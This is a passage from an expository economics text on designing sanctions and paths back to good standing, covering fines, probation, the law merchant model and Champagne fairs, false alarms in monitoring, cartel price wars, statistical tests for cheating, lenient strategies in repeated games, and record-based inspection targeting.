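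These limits concern willingness to pay, but a willing member may lack the cash. A restricted member earns 4 per period, less than the smallest workable fine, so it needs savings or credit. Instalments can solve this. If the member pays its whole 4 in each of two restricted periods and then returns, the expected cost of a violation is 8.55, which is enough to deter it.

### Demonstrated compliance

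The World Bank bars firms from its projects for offences such as fraud and corruption. Until 2010, it usually barred them for a fixed period. Since then, its standard sanction has required a firm to meet set conditions before the Bank releases it, in most cases by establishing a compliance programme that the Bank finds satisfactory (World Bank 2023). According to Miller's October 2025 slides, this is still the standard sanction.

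A compliance programme costs money, so it is subject to the same upper limit as a fine. A firm will set one up only if access to the Bank's projects is worth more than the programme costs. The World Bank (2021) reported that in fiscal 2021 its compliance office worked with 118 sanctioned parties on their conditions and found that 30 entities had met them. Some firms therefore find the cost acceptable, but these figures do not give a success rate, because firms can take years to qualify and those that never try are not counted.

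Elsewhere the condition is a stretch without violations, during which the member could violate. Suppose restriction in the running example lasts four periods, and the member earns 4 in each period it complies and 10 in each period it violates. The governance layer detects every violation, but its only response is to restart the four periods. The table gives the present value of what a member loses by violating if it would otherwise comply throughout.

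| Period of probation | Value of complying from here on | Loss from restarting the clock |
|---|---|---|
| First | 79.4 | 3.9 |
| Second | 83.7 | 8.3 |
| Third | 88.6 | 13.2 |
| Fourth | 94 | 18.6 |

The gain from violating is 6 in every period, and the sanction fails in the first period of probation because the member would lose less than that. It has no progress to lose yet, so a violation only delays its return by one period. Because the return is four periods away, the present value of that loss is δ⁴ × 6, or 3.9. The loss is larger in the fourth period, when a violation replaces an immediate return with four more periods of restriction.

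The member therefore violates in the first period of probation, which restarts the probation, and it goes on violating indefinitely. It earns 10 each time, as much as a complying member in good standing. As a result, members in good standing are no longer deterred either. Such a member would lose 18.6 if it violated and then served its probation properly. But if it keeps violating, it earns 16 once and 10 in every later period, which is worth 106, compared with 100 for complying.

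Changing the length of probation does not help. The loss in the first period is δ^T × L, which shrinks as probation gets longer. It is 5.4 with one period of probation, already less than 6, and 2.6 with eight. If the governance layer detected only half of the violations, every loss in the table would halve, so its choice of whom to inspect also matters.

One remedy is to begin with a period of suspension, during which the member cannot violate. One period of suspension followed by three of probation is worth the same to the member as four of probation, but the member first decides whether to comply in the second period, when it would lose 8.3 by violating. The governance layer could also limit what a member on probation can gain by violating, here to 3.9 or less, for instance by capping the size of its transactions.

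Restoring privileges in steps also works. Suppose the member earns 1, 3, 5 and 7 in the four periods instead of 4 in each. The whole sanction is about as severe as before, but a member who commits a violation in the first period now loses 6.8, because it gives up an improvement due in the next period. As in Abreu's stick and carrot, the harshest period comes first. New South Wales gives drivers an early reward of this kind. Offences can count towards a suspension for about three years, according to NSW Government's *How demerit points work*, but under a trial that began in 2023 a driver can have the tally reduced sooner. Times News Group's *Two million demerit points removed under NSW Gov scheme* reports that the driver must go 12 months without an offence.

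Setting a longer clock after a violation on probation does not solve the problem, because a member has even less to lose by violating in the first period of a longer clock. Permanent exclusion would solve it, since a member would then lose 39.4 by violating in the first period, but a member that slipped once on probation could never return.

### The law merchant

The best-known model of a return path based on payment is by Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*. It addresses how medieval merchants could trust strangers when no state could force a cheater to pay damages. Each trade is a prisoner's dilemma. Two honest traders earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, while the partner loses β. If both cheat, both earn 0, the same as if they had not traded.

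Traders can sustain honesty even if no pair ever meets twice, provided they know how their partners behaved in their last trade. A trader who has cheated regains good standing by dealing honestly for one round while his next partner cheats him. He will accept this punishment if δ is at least β/(1 + β), and the prospect of it deters cheating if δ is at least (α − 1)/(1 + β). But in a large community nobody knows what happened in other people's trades, and when Milgrom and colleagues remove this knowledge from the model, everyone cheats at every opportunity.

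They then add a judge, whom they call the law merchant, who keeps records and hears disputes but has no power to enforce his decisions. Each round has six steps:

1. Each trader can pay Q to ask the judge whether the partner has any unpaid judgments. Both partners learn who asked and what the judge answered.
2. The two trade, each honestly or not.
3. Either trader can complain to the judge at a cost of C, but only if he paid for a query in step 1.
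4. If an honest trader complains about a partner who cheated, the judge awards him damages of J. The judge makes no mistakes.
5. The cheat pays the damages or refuses. Paying costs him f(J), which is at least J and may be much more if, say, his wealth is in land.
6. The judge permanently records any judgment that remains unpaid.

In the equilibrium, every trader with a clean record makes a query. The pair trade honestly if both have asked and neither has an unpaid judgment, and otherwise they cheat each other. Victims complain, and a cheat pays unless he already has another judgment against him. Milgrom and colleagues prove that nobody gains by departing from these rules if and only if

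(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C).

The left-hand side is the value of future honest trade, net of the cost of queries. If paying the damages cost more than this, a cheat would refuse to pay and leave. Paying must also cost at least α − 1, or traders would profit from cheating even after paying the damages. Because f rises with the amount, f(J) ≥ f(C) means the damages must cover the cost of complaining, or victims would not complain.

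This is the same range as for a fine, with 1 − Q in place of L and α − 1 in place of g. The lower limit doesn't include p or δ because victims always complain and the damages are due immediately. The model also explains where detection comes from. The running example takes p as given, but here it depends on whether victims find it worthwhile to report. They do because they receive the damages, whereas they would get nothing from a sanction of time served.

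Queries pose a similar problem. A trader who checks a partner's record helps deter cheating against everyone but bears the cost alone. The model solves this by letting only traders who have made a query complain. If a trader skips the query, his partner cheats him and he earns 0 instead of 1 − Q. Querying is therefore worthwhile as long as Q is less than 1, which the main condition guarantees.

The condition can hold even when these costs are high. In the most extreme numerical example, a cheat earns 7, a query takes a third of the profit from honest trade, a complaint costs 3, and half of any payment is lost in transfer. With δ = 0.9, future trade is worth 0.667 × 9 = 6. The temptation to cheat, α − 1, is also 6, and a cheat must pay 6 to deliver the 3 that covers the victim's complaint. Only one judgment satisfies all three limits, and none would if traders were any less patient.

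Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so the judge hears no cases and traders pay only for queries. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, observes that the chance to clear one's name by paying is never used, and asks when institutions should offer such a clean slate. In the model, a cheat can pay only when the judge makes the award. But the offer keeps the record simple, because a trader who has paid is in the same position as one who never cheated, and the judge has to report only whether a judgment is unpaid.

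### A judge who takes bribes

The judge could use his power over reputations to extort traders. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who earns a small fee from queries and can demand a bribe from an honest trader by threatening to report falsely that the trader has an unpaid judgment. They assume he would carry out the threat.

A trader who refuses can skip the query and lose one round of trade, after which he goes back to earning 1 − Q. A trader who pays reveals that he can be made to pay. From then on the judge demands α − Q every time, which is everything the trader could make by querying and then cheating. With no profits left to look forward to, a trader who pays a bribe might as well cheat his current partner and ignore the judgment. Even a tiny bribe is therefore not worth paying if

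α − Q ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ).

If traders always refuse, the judge has no reason to make the threat, since he would gain nothing and lose his fee. The condition for refusing is stricter than the one for honest trade, because α − Q is larger than α − 1. In the extreme example, α − Q is 6.67 and future trade is worth only 6, so a trader would pay a small bribe. For traders to refuse, δ would have to be about 0.909 instead of 0.9.

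Milgrom and colleagues do not resolve a harder case, in which a trader with a genuine unpaid judgment bribes the judge to hide it, cheats the next partner and shares the proceeds with the judge. Both gain from the bribe, and the victim does not know about it.

### What happened at the Champagne fairs

Milgrom and colleagues were inspired by the fairs of Champagne, the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. They acknowledged that the fairs did not require queries. Instead, the authorities controlled entry and jailed merchants they caught cheating, so anyone trading there was presumably in good standing. Milgrom and colleagues still presented the fairs as a system that worked without a state to enforce contracts over long distances.

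Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, re-examined the historical evidence and concluded that the fairs had no private judges. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts. By the 1170s they had also appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Town and church courts competed for the same cases, and foreign merchants chose among them. Litigants could appeal from the wardens to higher courts, as a Genoese merchant did in 1306 when the wardens dismissed his claim for payment.

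The practice closest to the model is the fair-ban, which the wardens used against absconding debtors after about 1260. They wrote at least three times to the authorities where the debtor was living. If those authorities did nothing, the wardens could exclude all the merchants under their jurisdiction. In a case of 1299–1300, a Florentine in London owed money to a merchant from Prato, and the wardens threatened to ban London's merchants after the city's mayor had found that there was no debt. The procedure was slow, and merchants sometimes evaded bans. London put the wardens off for seven years in the 1290s, and merchants from Cahors attended the fairs in 1264 despite a ban. Edwards and Ogilvie find no evidence that bans enforced merchants' contracts between 1180 and 1260, when the fairs rose to their peak.

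Their evidence removes the model's main historical example, but part of the model's logic also appears in their explanation. The courts could reach a debtor only while he was in Champagne, so one who had left could escape by staying away. He had reason to pay if future trade at the fairs was worth more to him than absconding. The model puts the same upper limit on a judgment, but with a private judge instead of public courts. The proof that voluntary payment can sustain honest trade is also unaffected, because it depends on the model's assumptions and not on medieval history. But the fairs are not an example of voluntary payment sustaining honest trade without coercion.

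Scholars also disagree about whether medieval merchants had a common law of their own. Kadens (2024), in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, argues that they had little need of one, partly because local governments protected their rights. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, reports that archival research has found virtually no evidence of a universal customary law. *One More Time With Feeling*, a Mercatus Center paper, rejects the claim that the law merchant is a myth, but the claim it answers is mainly about modern commercial disputes. The model needs only a judge and a record of unpaid judgments, so it does not depend on whether a universal code existed.

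The decline of the fairs shows how a return path based on payment can stop working. In January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, French royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and confiscated their goods. The confiscation left some merchants unable to pay their debts, and they were then banned until they paid. Tax revenue from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9, which Edwards and Ogilvie blame on royal policy towards Flemish and Italian merchants. Sgard (2015), in *Global economic governance during the middle ages*, argues that the fairs' power over distant debtors had rested partly on their dominance of the market. The model implies that as trade moved elsewhere, the largest debt a merchant would pay to return became smaller.

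## Allowing for mistakes in detecting violations

So far, we have assumed that every sanctioned member had committed a violation. Real monitoring also produces false alarms, as when a marketplace hides an honest seller's listings because the post lost a parcel. In the running example, permanent exclusion was the better design as long as nobody served it. With false alarms, members that comply serve sanctions too, so the governance layer needs a way to readmit them.

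Suppose the false-alarm probability, q, is 0.05, so a complying member in good standing has a 5 per cent chance of triggering a sanction in each period. Under permanent exclusion, more than half of the members will be excluded after 14 periods and 99 per cent after 90, even if none of them commits a violation. In an inspection scheme, a group that nobody can leave would fill up in the same way. If a restriction lasts four periods instead, a complying member spends an average of 20 periods in good standing between sanctions, so in the long run about a sixth of the members are under restriction at any time.

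### How false alarms weaken deterrence

Let W be the difference in continuation value between good standing and the start of a restriction. By violating, a member gains g and raises its chance of a sanction from q to p. Compliance is therefore the best choice when

g ≤ δ(p − q)W.

To find W, let A = (1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ), which is the present value of receiving 1 in each of T periods. A restricted member earns L less per period than one in good standing, so without false alarms W would be AL. But a member in good standing also runs the risk of a false alarm, which costs it δqW per period in expectation. A restricted member doesn't face that risk until it returns. Good standing is therefore worth only L − δqW more per period than restriction, so W = A(L − δqW), which rearranges to

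W = AL/(1 + δqA).

The table applies this to the running example, with g = L = 6, δ = 0.9, p = 0.5 and q = 0.05. The last column gives the constant payoff per period that is worth as much to a complying member as the payoffs it expects.

| Sanction length T | Expected loss from violating | Complying member's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.25 | Members violate |
| 3 | 5.87 | Members violate |
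| 4 | 7.24 | 9.20 |
| 8 | 11.02 | 8.78 |
| Permanent | 16.76 | 8.14 |

Without false alarms, three periods of exclusion deterred violations, with an expected loss of 7.32 against a gain of 6. With false alarms, three periods are just too few, and the governance layer needs four. A complying member then averages 9.2 per period, compared with 8.1 under permanent exclusion. The 8.1 makes permanent exclusion look better than it is, because discounting at δ = 0.9 gives little weight to the distant future, when the member earns only 4.

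False alarms weaken the three-period sanction in two ways. A violation now raises the chance of a sanction by 45 percentage points instead of 50, which by itself would reduce the expected loss to 6.59, still enough to deter. But good standing is also worth less when a member can lose it without committing a violation, and this further reduces the expected loss to 5.87.

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) note that in the standard theory of law enforcement, convicting an innocent person harms deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one. In a repeated relationship, false alarms harm deterrence more than missed violations do, because they also lower W. With a four-period restriction, if the governance layer misses five more violations in every hundred, the expected loss falls from 7.24 to 6.43 and members still comply. If it instead sanctions five more compliant members in every hundred, the loss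 falls to 5.67 and members violate.

Some mistakes barely affect p − q. For example, the governance layer may blame a member for somebody else's violation, whether or not the member commits one itself. This risk raises p and q by similar amounts, so it weakens deterrence mainly by making good standing less valuable.

### The shortest sanction that still deters

A complying member averages 10 − δqW per period, so raising W beyond what deterrence requires only lowers that average. For a given quality of evidence, the governance layer should therefore choose the shortest sanction that still deters. In the running example that is four periods, which is slightly more severe than necessary. If the member earned about 8.8 in the fourth period instead of 4, the sanction would still be just enough to deter, and a complying member would average 9.33. A governance layer that is unsure how much members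 gain by violating may want to keep some of the extra severity.

No sanction that works by lowering the member's payoff can do better than 9.33. Deterrence requires δW to be at least g/(p − q), so false alarms cost a complying member at least

qg/(p − q) = g/(p/q − 1)

per period, or 0.67 in the example. The discount factor δ does not appear in this formula. More patient members need a shorter sanction, but false alarms still cost them at least as much. The cost depends on the temptation g and on the ratio p/q, which measures how much likelier a sanction is after a violation than after compliance.

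### Price wars that nobody deserves

The best-known model of sanctions triggered by error is about cartels. In Green and Porter (1984), *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, each firm chooses its output every period and then sees only the market price, which depends on total output and random demand. When the price is low, a firm can't tell whether a rival overproduced or demand was weak.

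The firms agree on a trigger price and keep output low as long as the market price stays above it. If the price falls below it, they start a price war, in which they all produce their one-shot equilibrium outputs and earn less for a fixed number of periods. They then return to low output. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this, but if they ignored low prices, each of them would gain by overproducing. They are also willing to take part in a price war because, in a one-shot equilibrium, no firm can gain by changing only its own output.

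Here q is the chance that the price falls below the trigger when nobody cheats, and p is the chance that it does so when one firm overproduces. A lower trigger price means fewer price wars when nobody has cheated, but also a smaller chance of punishing a firm that cheats. The firms can also reduce g by producing slightly more than the amount that maximises their joint profit. This leaves each firm with noticeably less to gain by cheating and lowers joint profit very little, because profit is nearly flat around its maximum.

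Green and Porter assume a particular form of punishment. Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, look for the best arrangement without restricting its form. An arrangement specifies what everyone does today and the continuation value each player gets after each possible signal. Those continuation values must themselves come from equilibria. They call a set of values self-generating if suitable play today, followed by continuation values from the same set, can produce every value in it. Every value in such a set is an equilibrium value, so finding equilibria over an infinite future reduces to a problem about a single period.

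They also prove a "bang-bang" result, which is that the arrangement needs only continuation values at the extreme points of the equilibrium set, the points that are not averages of others. Under certain conditions, efficient equilibria must have this form. In a cartel that treats its members alike, the extreme points are the best and the worst equilibrium. *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010) quotes Pearce's explanation that after each period the firms either restart the best equilibrium or begin the worst, so they produce only two quantities. The worst equilibrium need not last forever, because the price in each period of it determines whether the firms return to the best one.

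Using only the worst punishment is compatible with choosing the shortest sanction, because the shortest-sanction rule takes the evidence as given, whereas Pearce and his co-authors also choose which signals trigger the punishment. A milder punishment would have to follow a wider range of prices, and the additional prices are weaker evidence of cheating.

The running example shows the same effect. Suppose the governance layer acts only on strong evidence, which lowers p from 0.5 to 0.2 and q from 0.05 to 0.005. Restrictions must then last nine periods instead of four, but a complying member averages 9.84 instead of 9.20 because false alarms occur once in 200 periods instead of once in 20. A designer should therefore set the standard of evidence and the length of the sanction together. Issuing a warning first also raises the evidence required before a sanction.

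### Signals that identify the violator

A low price does not reveal which firm cheated, so a price war hurts every firm. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) shows that patient players can avoid nearly all of this waste if signals distinguish between them. Its central condition is that, for every pair of players, there is some way of playing the game from which no deviation by one produces the same distribution of signals as a deviation by the other. In a cartel of identical firms, an extra unit of output has the same effect on the price whichever firm produces it, so the condition fails if they all produce the same amount.

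When signals do distinguish between players, the group can punish a suspect by transferring value to the others instead of destroying it. Suppose the governance layer in the running example fines a member 14.8 after each alarm, shares the money among the rest, and does not restrict anyone who pays. The fine is just large enough to deter a violation that gains 6. A complying member pays an average of 0.74 per period because of false alarms, but receives the same amount on average from other members' fines, so its average payoff is still 10. This works only if members cannot trigger alarms against one another to collect the money. If members cannot pay each other, they can shift future business away from the suspect, but this deters only a member patient enough to care about losing it.

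*Fudenberg Levine and Maskin* (2010) sets out the technical requirements. The signals must tell two players apart and must also distinguish each player's possible actions from one another. If the theorem's threat is a return to a one-shot equilibrium, it is enough that one way of playing meets both requirements. The version with minimax threats also requires the signals to distinguish each player's actions under every combination of pure actions.

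Almost all games meet the first version's requirements if there are at least as many possible signals as the total number of actions available to any two players. Two members who can each comply or violate have four actions in total. A single pass or fail for their joint work gives only two signals, while a separate pass or fail for each member gives four. Radner, Myerson and Maskin gave an earlier example in which inefficiency is unavoidable, which Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin attribute to its small number of possible outcomes.

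Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information*, apply the theorem to firms that agree to tell each other about security breaches. Each firm benefits from the others' disclosures but would rather hide its own breaches, because disclosure can damage its reputation and share price. Nobody can fully verify what a firm reports. Naghizadeh and Liu show that a system for rating the firms' reports can support full disclosure among sufficiently patient firms, even if the ratings are sometimes wrong. Without a central rater, the firms can achieve the same by telling each other which firms they believe are complying.

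### Judging the record instead of the event

A governance layer can also make fewer mistakes by waiting until it has seen more of a member's conduct. Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses that May Have Been Committed by Accident*, considers acts such as leaving income off a tax return, which may be deliberate or accidental. Society sees the act but can't tell whether it was intended. If society and the individual interact only once, a lenient policy encourages deliberate offences, while a strict one punishes people for accidents.

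If they meet repeatedly, society can base its decision on the person's record. Let a be the rate at which accidents happen. Under Rubinstein's policy, society punishes an act in period t + 1 only if the frequency of such acts over the first t periods exceeds a by more than

√(2k·a(1 − a)·ln ln t / t),

where k is any number above 1. With an accident rate of 5 per cent and k = 1.1, a person's next act brings punishment only if the record exceeds 9.0 per cent after 100 periods, 6.4 per cent after 1,000 and 5.5 per cent after 10,000.

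The margin must shrink at the right speed. If it does, the record of someone who never offends deliberately will exceed it only finitely many times, by a theorem in probability called the law of the iterated logarithm. Without a margin, society would punish that person infinitely often. With a constant margin, people could offend deliberately at half that rate and almost never face punishment. Under the shrinking margin, deliberate offending can't raise a person's long-run average payoff, and the policy is the best available to society.

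Rubinstein assumes that both sides care only about long-run averages, so payoffs in any finite number of periods don't matter to them. With discounting, people can exploit a good record. Someone with five accidental acts in the first 100 periods could offend deliberately in each of the next five periods before another act would bring punishment. If the discount factor δ is 0.9 and each offence gains the offender 6, the five offences have a present value of 24.6 when the first is committed.

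Radner's review strategies, developed in the 1980s for principal-agent relationships, allow for discounting. The agent's output depends on both effort and luck. The principal adds up the output over a review of fixed length and accepts the total unless it falls well short of what steady effort would normally produce. If it does, a punishment phase of fixed length follows, and then a new review begins with a clean record. If the principal and agent are both patient enough, they can come close to the payoffs of full cooperation.

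Suppose the governance layer in the running example reviews ten periods at a time and imposes a sanction only after three or more alarms. It then sanctions a complying member after 1.2 per cent of reviews, even though such a member has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in ten periods. A member that violates in all ten periods is sanctioned 94.5 per cent of the time. But a single violation raises the risk of a sanction by less than 3 percentage points, and a member with no alarms after eight periods can violate in the last two without any risk. Even permanent exclusion would not deter a single violation unless δ were at least 0.97.

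### A test with a lifetime guarantee

In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) use explicit statistical tests to look for violations in the record of play. They compare their approach to anti-doping programmes, which track an athlete's biological measurements over time and impose sanctions when innocent variation becomes an unlikely explanation. In their model, players agree to choose their actions at random with certain probabilities, but each sees only the actions the others take. If two players have agreed to toss a coin between two actions, no single choice between those actions can prove that either player is cheating.

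In the first version of the test, each player has a score that starts at 1. After each action, the other players multiply the score by the probability of that action as estimated from the player's past choices, divided by the agreed probability. If the player keeps to the agreement, the score does not rise on average, so Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches a high cut-off. Once anyone's score reaches the cut-off, all the players switch permanently to a one-shot equilibrium.

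With two players and a 5 per cent limit on the chance of ever punishing by mistake, the cut-off is 40. A player who favours one action 80 per cent of the time would score about 2.1 after ten rounds, 10.3 after twenty and 58 after thirty, if their choices match that frequency exactly. The 5 per cent limit covers the infinite future, whereas the running example has a 5 per cent risk in every period. Permanent exclusion is much easier to defend when a governance layer can offer such a guarantee.

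Capitaine and colleagues prove that the test catches significant cheating in finite expected time, but under the restrictive assumption that the cheat uses the same probabilities in every round. Compliance is then an approximate Nash equilibrium, so small gains from cheating may remain. The longer detection takes, the more patient players must be for this equilibrium to hold.

The equilibrium isn't subgame-perfect, because a player with a long good record can cheat for longer before being caught. In the coin-toss example, a player who always picks the same action from the start is caught after 9 rounds, but one who first splits a hundred choices evenly can then pick the same action for 41 rounds.

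The second version divides the game into blocks and compares the frequency of each action within each block with the agreed probabilities. It covers every kind of cheating, and compliance is approximately subgame-perfect after all but a small share of histories. But each block brings a new chance of error, and the punishment is still permanent. Capitaine and colleagues prove that if the test is reasonably strict, players who genuinely randomise are certain to be punished eventually, just as permanent exclusion eventually removes every complier in the running example.

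They argue that this usually happens late enough to have little effect on payoffs, but that holds only if the players are extraordinarily patient. For two players with two actions each and an approximation error of 0.1, their formula gives blocks of about 1.1 million rounds. The constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, but the result is still of little use for members with δ = 0.9.

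### Generous and contrite players

When members police each other without a governance layer, a single mistake can cause lasting damage. Under tit-for-tat, one accidental defection starts a cycle of retaliation that lasts until another accident changes the pattern. Game theorists have proposed two fixes.

A player using generous tit-for-tat overlooks some defections at random. Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the partner 4, the discount factor δ is 7/8, and each intended action has a one in eight chance of coming out as the opposite. By the one-shot deviation test, punishing 38 per cent of defections is then just enough to make cooperation worthwhile. If both players punish more often, each would do better to cooperate even when the strategy calls for punishment. Ordinary tit-for-tat punishes every defection, so it is not an equilibrium here.

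Contrite tit-for-tat gives a player who defects by accident a way back. The player cooperates in the next round and accepts one round of punishment without retaliating, after which both cooperate again. The cheating trader in the model by Milgrom and colleagues regained good standing in the same way when everyone could see past trades. This works only if both players agree on who made the mistake. If one wrongly thinks the other defected, the accused player has nothing to be contrite about and treats the punishment as a new offence.

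### Leniency in the laboratory

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how people handle such mistakes. They had 384 subjects at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one. In the main treatments, a computer reversed one intended action in eight. Subjects knew when it had reversed their own action, but could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. The benefit of cooperation to the partner was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times its cost, depending on the treatment.

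At a ratio of 1.5, always defecting is the only equilibrium, and subjects cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds. At the higher ratios, where cooperation can be an equilibrium, they cooperated in 49 to 61 per cent. These figures come from the last four games of each session, when subjects had some experience.

Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish leniency, which means not punishing a first defection, from forgiveness, which means returning to cooperation after punishing. When the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperation was highest, subjects were lenient 66 per cent of the time and forgiving 32 per cent of the time, against 42 and 19 per cent in a control treatment without errors.

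The researchers then estimated how many subjects used each of 20 strategies and simulated how well each strategy would do against that mix. The table gives expected payoffs in points per game for five of the strategies.

| Strategy | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 2.5 | Ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Grim trigger | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Grim trigger after three bad rounds in a row | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
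| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Tit-for-two-tats (punishes only after two defections in a row) | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |

At the highest ratio, tit-for-two-tats earned the most of any strategy that subjects used, and grim trigger earned 19 per cent less. But a version of grim trigger that punished only after three bad rounds did nearly as well as the forgiving strategies, so leniency could make up for most of what a strategy lost by not forgiving. Games averaged only about eight rounds, which limited the losses from never forgiving. At a ratio of 1.5, leniency lost money because too few partners cooperated.

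Lenient strategies can also be exploited. Tit-for-two-tats isn't an equilibrium in any of the treatments, because a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating does better against it. At the highest ratio, a player who defected once at the start and then followed tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any strategy in the table, but the estimated share of subjects who did this was zero. An estimated 23 per cent of subjects always defected at that ratio, although doing so earned the least. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that people who never try cooperating have little chance to learn that it pays.

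Errors can even make a lenient strategy stable. A grim trigger that waits for two consecutive rounds with a defection isn't an equilibrium without errors, because a player can defect once without being punished. When errors are possible, a player who defects once risks an error in the next round that ends cooperation for good. At the highest ratio, this risk makes the strategy an equilibrium for error rates between about 3 and 28 per cent.

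Most of the leniency in the data seems to have come from players who looked back over several rounds, not from random generosity. The 20 strategies did not include contrite tit-for-tat. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the experiment. Camerer and colleagues made that attempt in 2016, and it succeeded.

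## Using compliance records to decide whom to inspect

Inspections cost money, so a governance layer usually has to choose whom to inspect. It can inspect members with recent violations more often than the rest. This focuses inspections where violations seem likely and gives members another reason to comply, because a good record brings fewer inspections.

Economists took up the idea partly to explain a puzzle in US environmental enforcement. Regulators seldom fined polluters, and the fines were small, but firms appeared to comply much of the time. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, reports that in an average year Connecticut regulators knew of about 800 violations and imposed penalties in only 21 cases, averaging $221. By Becker's reasoning, hardly any firm facing such penalties should comply. Landsberger and Meilijson (1982) and Greenberg, in *Avoiding tax avoidance*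 (1984), had already analysed tax audits that depend on a taxpayer's record. In 1988 Harrington applied the approach to pollution and offered it as a solution to the puzzle.

### Two groups and four policies

Harrington's regulator divides firms into a lenient group, which corresponds to good standing, and an inspected group. As Cason and Gangadharan describe the model in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, each period a firm either pays a compliance cost, c, or violates, so c corresponds to the violation gain, g. The regulator inspects firms in the lenient group with probability p1 and fines violators F1. In the inspected group, the probability, p2, and the fine, F2, are both higher. Inspections are always accurate.

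A firm in the lenient group moves to the inspected group for the next period if an inspector finds a violation. A firm in the inspected group returns to the lenient group with probability u if an inspector finds it complying. Otherwise it stays where it is.

Let V1 and V2 be the discounted total costs that a firm expects when it starts in the lenient and the inspected group. They depend on what it does in each:

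- Comply in the lenient group: V1 = c + δV1
- Violate in the lenient group: V1 = p1F1 + δ[p1V2 + (1 − p1)V1]
- Comply in the inspected group: V2 = c + δ[p2uV1 + (1 − p2u)V2]
- Violate in the inspected group: V2 = p2F2 + δV2

A policy combines one choice for each group, so there are four policies. Solving the two matching equations together gives the cost of each policy. The table lists these costs for inspection rates of 0.2 and 0.5, fines of 50 and 300, a compliance cost of 200 and δ = 0.9.

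| Policy | Lenient group, u = 0.9 | Inspected group, u = 0.9 | Lenient group, u = 0.1 | Inspected group, u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Comply only in the lenient group | 2,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Comply only in the inspected group | 599 | 877 | 1,152 | 1,737 |
| Never comply | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

When a firm in the inspected group is likely to return to the lenient group, it does best to comply in the inspected group and violate in the lenient one. Starting from the inspected group, this policy costs the firm 877, compared with 1,500 if it never complies. When return is unlikely, the same policy costs 1,737, so the firm prefers never to comply. Harrington proved that complying only in the lenient group is never the best policy, whatever the numbers.

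### Leverage

Economists use the term "leverage" when a firm complies even though compliance costs more than the expected fine in that period. In the inspected group, the firm pays 200 to comply although the expected fine for violating is only 150.

The extra incentive is the chance to leave. A firm that never complies faces total costs of 1,500 in the inspected group and 1,000 in the lenient one, so leaving is worth 500 to it. If it complies for one period when u is 0.9, it has a 0.45 chance of moving, which is worth 0.9 × 0.45 × 500 = 202.5 today. It therefore complies as long as c is at most 150 + 202.5 = 352.5. When u is 0.1, the chance of return adds only 22.5, and the limit falls to 172.5. In general, a firm complies in the inspected group if

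c ≤ p2F2 + δp2uW, where W = (p2F2 − p1F1)/(1 − δ(1 − p1)).

W is the value that a firm that never complies places on leaving the inspected group. The regulator can increase W by charging no fine in the lenient group and the highest possible fine in the inspected group, as Harrington recommended. This policy fits the observation that regulators let most violators off.

Making return as likely as possible is a mistake, however, because the firm complies only while it is in the inspected group, and a higher u shortens its time there. In the long run it spends a share p1/(p1 + p2u) of its time in that group, which is 31 per cent when u is 0.9 and 64 per cent when u is just above 0.222. If u is any lower, the firm stops complying altogether. A firm with a compliance cost of 100 complies in the inspected group at either value of u in the table, so lowering u from 0.9 to 0.1 raises its compliance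 from 31 to 80 per cent of periods.

### A lower status must cost something to those who comply

The firm in the example violates whenever it is in the lenient group. Suppose it planned to always comply. It would pay 200 per period in either group, so a move to the inspected group would cost it nothing. Violating once in the lenient group would save it 200 and cost it only the expected fine of 10. Always complying therefore fails the one-shot deviation test for any firm whose compliance cost is above 10.

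Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, observes that the inspected group is "no threat to a firm that is always in compliance". If a regulator wants full compliance, she concludes, dividing firms into groups is no better than inspecting them all at the same rate.

In any system of sanctions, moving violators to a lower status helps make steady compliance an equilibrium only if members in that status are worse off even when they comply. The restriction in the running example meets this condition, because a restricted member loses 6 per period. If the governance layer replaced the restriction with closer inspection alone, a complying member would earn 10 in either status. It could then gain 6 by violating and lose nothing from being moved to the lower status.

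Harrington's regulator could meet the requirement by imposing a burden, such as exclusion from public contracts, on every firm in the inspected group, whether or not it complies. For the firm with a compliance cost of 200 to comply in both groups, the burden would have to be worth about 533 per period if u is 0.9, but only about 161 if u is 0.1. The burden has to be heavier when u is high because a firm that expects to return quickly bears it for less time. An easy return therefore encourages members who have lost their standing to comply, but weakens compliance among those who still have it.

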